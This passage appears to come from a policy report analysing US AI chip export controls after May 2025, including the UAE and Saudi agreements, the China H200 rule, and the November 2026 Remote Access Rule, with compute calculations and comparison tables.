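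Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep a related part of the rule in its replacement. They wanted incentives for companies to keep most of the infrastructure used for frontier training in the United States, and strong security conditions for data centers abroad. They were worried about losing an American advantage rather than about the danger of the models themselves.

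The companies' silence is weak evidence about whether Tier 2 countries would have accepted the training limit. Nvidia earned money from every chip it sold, whatever the buyer trained, so the caps threatened its sales far more than paragraph 7 did. Microsoft and Oracle could still have served ordinary customers in Malaysia under the limit and trained their own largest models in Tier 1. Foreign developers that wanted to own a frontier model had the most to lose, and few were close to training a model with 10^26 operations in early 2025.

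Governments had even less reason to object to limits on training, because the rule did not ask them to give it up. The European worry was about getting enough chips for supercomputers that would train models. A government that wanted more chips had to challenge the caps first, because a right to train frontier models is of little use without the hardware.

The reaction to the rule is good evidence that close US partners disliked being ranked below other partners and would press for exemptions before offering concessions. It shows almost nothing about what they would have demanded in exchange for limiting training. To find out, the United States would have had to ask a government or company with both the chips and the ambition to train a frontier model, and BIS dropped the rule before any company in Tier 2 had to decide whether to accept such a limit.

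## Access negotiated country by country after May 2025

After May 2025 the United States granted access to its chips through separate deals and rules, on different terms each time. It made agreements with two Gulf states, set up a program to promote American AI abroad, and reopened part of the Chinese market. It also drafted a new worldwide rule and dropped it. In November 2026 BIS removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations and imposed new controls on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.

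### The Gulf agreements

On 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for cooperation on AI. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. If all were B200s, they would total 18 billion TPP a year, or about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. The country allocation under the Diffusion Rule was 50,000 H100 equivalents for three years, not counting validated companies' chips.

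In return, the Emirates promised to protect the chips from diversion and to match its investment in data centers at home with investment in American ones. Press reports described the match as dollar for dollar. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said the Emirates had reaffirmed its commitment to the matching investments.

A matching investment costs the investor much less than its face value. An Emirati fund that puts $1 billion into a data center in Texas owns a share of it and earns a return. The fund gives up only the difference between that return and what the money would have earned elsewhere. If the difference is two percentage points, the cost is $20 million a year. A state with large oil revenues can easily afford this, while Kenya, for example, would struggle to raise the billion. Requiring investment in return for access therefore favours rich partners, whether or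 not they are willing to limit what they develop.

The matching commitment resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American universal VEUs keep half of their computing power in the United States, in that both are meant to keep construction abroad from outpacing construction in the United States. But the Emirati commitment does this by adding computing power in the United States, and it doesn't restrict how the Emirates uses its own.

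BIS wrote the arrangement into the regulations in July 2026. The rule moved the Emirates out of Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and into A:5, the group for the closest partners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, abstract). BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips sent there, unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. That list consists of the Emirati government, two Emirati companies and eight large American technology companies (Mondaq, *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, 2026). Other Emirati companies can apply to join it by asking BIS for an advisory opinion (Mondaq, *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status*, 2026).

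The approved list works much like VEU status, since BIS vets the buyer once and suppliers can then ship without further licences. However, the permission for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). This gives BIS more leverage, because it can simply let the permission lapse. To punish a VEU, BIS would have had to find a breach and revoke the company's status, perhaps against the wishes of the State Department and the company's American suppliers. Like revocation, expiry would stop only future shipments.

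The list is also more generous to the Emirati state than the Diffusion Rule was. Government agencies, excluding state-owned companies, can receive chips without a licence. The abstract mentions no quota or training limit, so a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi could apparently build a cluster of any size and train any model on it.

Saudi Arabia made its agreement in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The two governments signed an AI partnership, and the crown prince raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then authorised the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. GB300s are Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips for its largest systems. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

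At 60,000 TPP per chip, each company's 35,000 chips come to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times a Tier 2 country's allocation. Using 16-bit numbers and running at 40 percent of their peak rate, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The two governments announced no limit on such a run. The United States did not ask for one, so the agreements are little evidence of whether Saudi Arabia or the Emirates would have refused a limit.

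### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320 to promote complete packages of American AI to foreign buyers. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited groups of companies to propose packages between 1 April and 30 June 2026. Each package must cover five layers: hardware and data center infrastructure, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

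Most of the conditions fall on the sellers:

- An American company must lead the group.
- The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States.
- Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the AI model, with some flexibility for open models.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category for adversaries such as China.
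- The group must describe its security measures and the American standards, or comparable ones, that they follow.

In exchange, the government may promote the package, refer the group to public lenders and give priority to its export licence applications, but it guarantees none of these. A group accepted into the program can still fail to get a licence.

The call for proposals does not ask foreign buyers to limit their own AI development, but it might still make them less interested in pursuing it. A ministry that gets a good American model with its servers has less reason to pay for a national one. CNAS hoped for this effect when it recommended offering partners useful applications.

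However, in exceptional cases the program lets a foreign company, which it calls a "National Champion Enterprise", supply the chips or the model for a package in its own country. The Brazilian government, for example, could in theory get American help deploying a Brazilian model if the Commerce Department decided that this served American interests. The program is meant to win customers from Chinese suppliers, and a national model running on American chips serves that purpose almost as well as an American model.

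### H200-class chips for China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if the US government received a 25 percent cut (Pillsbury, 2026). Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the regulations. It promised case-by-case review for these and similar chips if the exporter met certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

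To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. National Law Review puts the MI325X at 20,919 TPP, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit just above that chip. The H200 is well under the limit at about 15,800, while the B200 exceeds it at 36,000. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the TPP formula's omission of memory.

The Diffusion Rule would have kept Tier 2 companies about a generation behind by limiting how much computing power they could have, whereas the China rule limits which chips a buyer can have. This makes large clusters more expensive to build and run, because a Chinese company needs more than two H200s, and more electricity, to match the TPP of one B200. The rule does not stop a company with enough money from linking more H200s.

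The government collects its 25 percent through an import tariff. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the United States raised its import tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government did not charge Nvidia for each sale to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and BIS requires testing in the United States before they go on to China, so they pass through American customs, where the tariff applies. On a chip worth $25,000, the tariff is $6,250.

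The exporter must also meet several conditions that appear in the Federal Register text:

- American customers must have enough supply, and the sales must not use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale must not violate existing bans on certain users and uses, including military ones.
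- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

The first two protect American buyers from a shortage. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, which is ten times the ordinary allocation of a Tier 2 country under the Diffusion Rule. Because American companies are moving to newer chips, the 50% cap may allow few sales if BIS counts only this year's H200 sales in the United States, but it allows many if BIS counts all H200s ever sold there.

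Chinese companies pay more for chips but do not have to limit the models they train. A bank that wants a chatbot and a laboratory that wants a frontier model face the same price increase, and the laboratory is more likely to think the chips are worth it. The rule leaves BIS to distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones when it reviews each application, with the existing bans on military use as its main basis for refusal.

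### The withdrawn draft of early 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department was working on another worldwide rule. It never published the draft, so press reports are the only source for its terms. They described thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, with requirements that grew with the size of the order and included inspections and investment in the United States.

At 60,000 TPP each, 1,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the yearly limit for small orders under the Diffusion Rule. The upper step was equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, more than twice the highest ceiling for a national VEU. National Law Review uses a lower figure, 54,000 TPP, for the closely related B300, which would reduce both H100 equivalents by a tenth.

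Setting requirements by order size has an advantage over country quotas, because a hospital in Malta placing a small order would have faced different requirements from a cloud company in India placing a large one, and would not have had to compete for a national allocation. Governments could also have seen what was required of them in a published schedule. However, the reported requirement for the largest orders was investment, with no reported limit on training, even though 200,000 GB300s could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the Diffusion Rule's threshold, in about two months.

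The administration withdrew the draft in March. A government that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips then had to negotiate without a schedule, and the Gulf agreements were its main guide to what Washington expected.

### Who is renting the chips

BIS released its next general rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. This Remote Access Rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, and requires the supplier to find out whether a data center has such customers.

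Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. There are no licence exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four of Nvidia's largest GB300 racks would exceed the threshold.

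Suppose a data center in Poland orders 1,000 B200s and plans to rent 200 to one Chinese company and 150 to another. The first company's share is 7.2 million TPP and the second's is 5.4 million. Neither share exceeds the threshold, but their total of 12.6 million does, so the supplier needs a licence for the sale. Moving one customer to another building would not remove this requirement if the two sites shared their computing work, because BIS adds up "linked data centers".

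WilmerHale calls the threshold of 12 million TPP notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed small orders of more than twice that amount. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the Diffusion Rule's covered a single buyer's purchases in a year, while this one covers all the computing power that a data center provides to Chinese and similar customers. But the threshold is certainly low for training. It equals about 758 H100s, and a Chinese developer using that many would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The developer could do much more with those chips by running a finished model.

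The rule exempts data centers that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese video app can rent any number of chips in Singapore to choose which clip to show next, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. If the app also uses the chips to generate clips, the exemption no longer applies.

National Law Review also notes a larger gap. The new control does not cover renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company, because those chips have not left the United States. BIS may be less worried about such customers because American authorities can inspect the data center and order it to stop serving them. A rule meant only to keep computing power from Chinese developers would have covered those data centers too.

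### Customer checks and later changes

A supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking about a data center's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. A server maker selling to a data center in Poland therefore has to look into the data center's customers and their owners.

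The checks also cover customers who work for someone else. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, helps to train one, or provides a finished model to one, the chip supplier may need a licence just as if the Chinese company had rented the chips itself. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" and defines even recommender systems as "SI tools".

This part of the rule affects AI development more directly than anything else the United States adopted after May 2025. Whether it applies depends on whom the model is for, and it has no threshold for the model's size. A Brazilian developer could train the largest model in the world for Brazilian customers without triggering section 744.24. If the same developer rented 1,000 H100s and sold a modest translation model to a Chinese bank, the data center might have trouble under that section. It is unclear how BIS would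 count the chips if the bank were one of hundreds of customers.

A data center's obligations continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, for which the owner needs authorisation. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define "significant volume" here, though the 12 million threshold is a reasonable guess.

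BIS also reinterpreted its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China. It now says these words always covered a data center where a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing power. Under this reading, a data center with only 500 H100s can violate the older rule by renting 300 to one Chinese customer, even though those 300 total less than 5 million TPP. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Many will resent this, because BIS had told the industry for years that providing computing capacity was not an export.

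### Five countries and the Emirates

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. If the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, the supplier needs no licence but must report each month on the parties, the chips, their quantity and their TPP.

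National Law Review lists what BIS will consider in each case: the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. If Malaysia's government cooperates, its companies should therefore have a better chance of approval. But the government cannot tell how much better, because BIS set no allocation and no presumption of approval.

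For a Malaysian buyer, this is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in several ways. The buyer has lost the small-order exception and the presumption of approval, so it now needs a licence even for a single server and cannot predict whether BIS will grant it. But there is no ceiling, so BIS could approve 200,000 chips for one Malaysian company.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, and companies with blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, the same article reports. Like the task force Malaysia formed in 2025, this plan would help detect smuggling but would not limit what AI models anyone trains.

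The United Arab Emirates kept the terms it received in July. Buyers on the approved list need no licence, and BIS presumes approval for most others. Saudi Arabia remains in a group for which BIS also presumes approval. Legal 500 notes that the Emirati terms do not override the data center control, so even an approved company in Abu Dhabi has to stay below 12 million TPP for Chinese customers or get a licence.

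The table shows what a buyer of 5,000 H100s would have needed under the Diffusion Rule and what it needs now, if the data center has no Chinese customers.

| Buyer and location | Diffusion Rule | Since November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish company in Poland | Licence within the country allocation, or national VEU status | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Same as the Polish company | Licence, with case-by-case review |
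| American company in Malaysia | Licence, or VEU status | No licence, but monthly reports by the supplier |
| Emirati company in the Emirates | Same as the Polish company | No licence if approved; otherwise a licence, with a presumption of approval |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Same as the Polish company | Licence, with a presumption of approval |

Poland has gained the most from the change, because its companies need no licence and face no cap. Singapore and Malaysia had free access before the Diffusion Rule and regained it when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, but they have now lost it again. The new list of five countries matches the risk of diversion more closely than Tier 2 did, although BIS again relied on its own assessment and published no criteria for leaving the list.

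### Doubts about the new rule

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export and transfer of items, but a company that rents out computing power ships nothing to its customer. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS can answer that it is controlling the chips, since the law covers transfers within a foreign country and a new use counts as a transfer. That argument is more convincing for chips about to be shipped than for chips that have been in the same rack for two years.

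In its announcement, BIS attributed both the text of the rule and the decision to write it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. If BIS was reluctant, it may grant licences generously or spend little on enforcement.

The rule also affects chip designers and the foundries that supply them. To stop Chinese companies from having their own chips made abroad, BIS now requires a licence when a foundry supplies certain advanced chips to a designer without approved or authorised status. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

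Most responses so far have come from law firms advising their clients. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Companies have good reason to ask how BIS will decide case-by-case applications and what happens to a data center that applies within the 90 days and is refused.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule, and what remains of it

The Remote Access Rule also ended 18 months of legal uncertainty. On 19 November 2025 Senator Warren had asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release suspending the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, as Pillsbury reports. If it was, the law might have required the administration to submit it to Congress. The Diffusion Rule had also moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies to a different section of the regulations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some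 exporters asked whether BIS had suspended the older requirement too.

BIS has now removed the country tiers and their allocations, the exceptions for Tier 1 and for small orders, both kinds of VEU status for data centers, and the control on model weights. The older VEU program for other goods continues. The table compares what the United States has asked for in return for chips since January 2025.

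| Arrangement | What the United States offered | What it asked for | Limit on AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Rule, national VEU status (never enforced) | Up to 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027 | Security, reporting, and conditions on suppliers, staff and customers | No training of controlled models outside Tier 1 |
| Emirati framework, from May 2025 | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year; later, licence-free access for approved buyers | Matching investment in the United States and protection against diversion | None announced |
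| Saudi agreement, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Security and reporting, alongside a large investment pledge | None announced |
| AI Exports Program | Government promotion and priority in licensing | American content and ownership, and no partners from countries of concern | None |
| China rule, January 2026 | H200-class chips under licence | A 25 percent tariff, a volume cap, testing and customer screening | None beyond existing bans on military and similar uses |
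| Draft rule, withdrawn March 2026 | Larger orders in steps | Inspections and investment | None reported |
| Remote Access Rule, November 2026 | Continued supply to foreign data centers | Customer checks, and licences above 12 million TPP for Chinese customers | None on models for other customers; a licence may be necessary to train models for Chinese companies |

Only the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule survive as BIS wrote them. That rule keeps a chip under American control even after a foreign company builds it into a server. Neither provision was a condition that buyers accepted in return for access.

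BIS has replaced some of the VEU conditions with other requirements. National VEUs had to send BIS a list of their customers, whereas now every supplier must carry out a customer check, in any country outside the United States. VEUs needed permission to rent chips to any company based outside Tier 1 for training controlled models. The new rule on renting applies to companies based in arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and covers much more than training. BIS has not carried over the general requirements on data center security, staff and Chinese network equipment, though it may still ask for similar measures in individual licences or agreements.

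Nothing has replaced the ban on training models of 10^26 operations outside Tier 1. The Brazilian developer that wanted to train a national model can now do so on any chips that BIS licenses to it, unless the licence forbids it. It can also give its own government a copy of the weights, which would have required an American licence under the Diffusion Rule.
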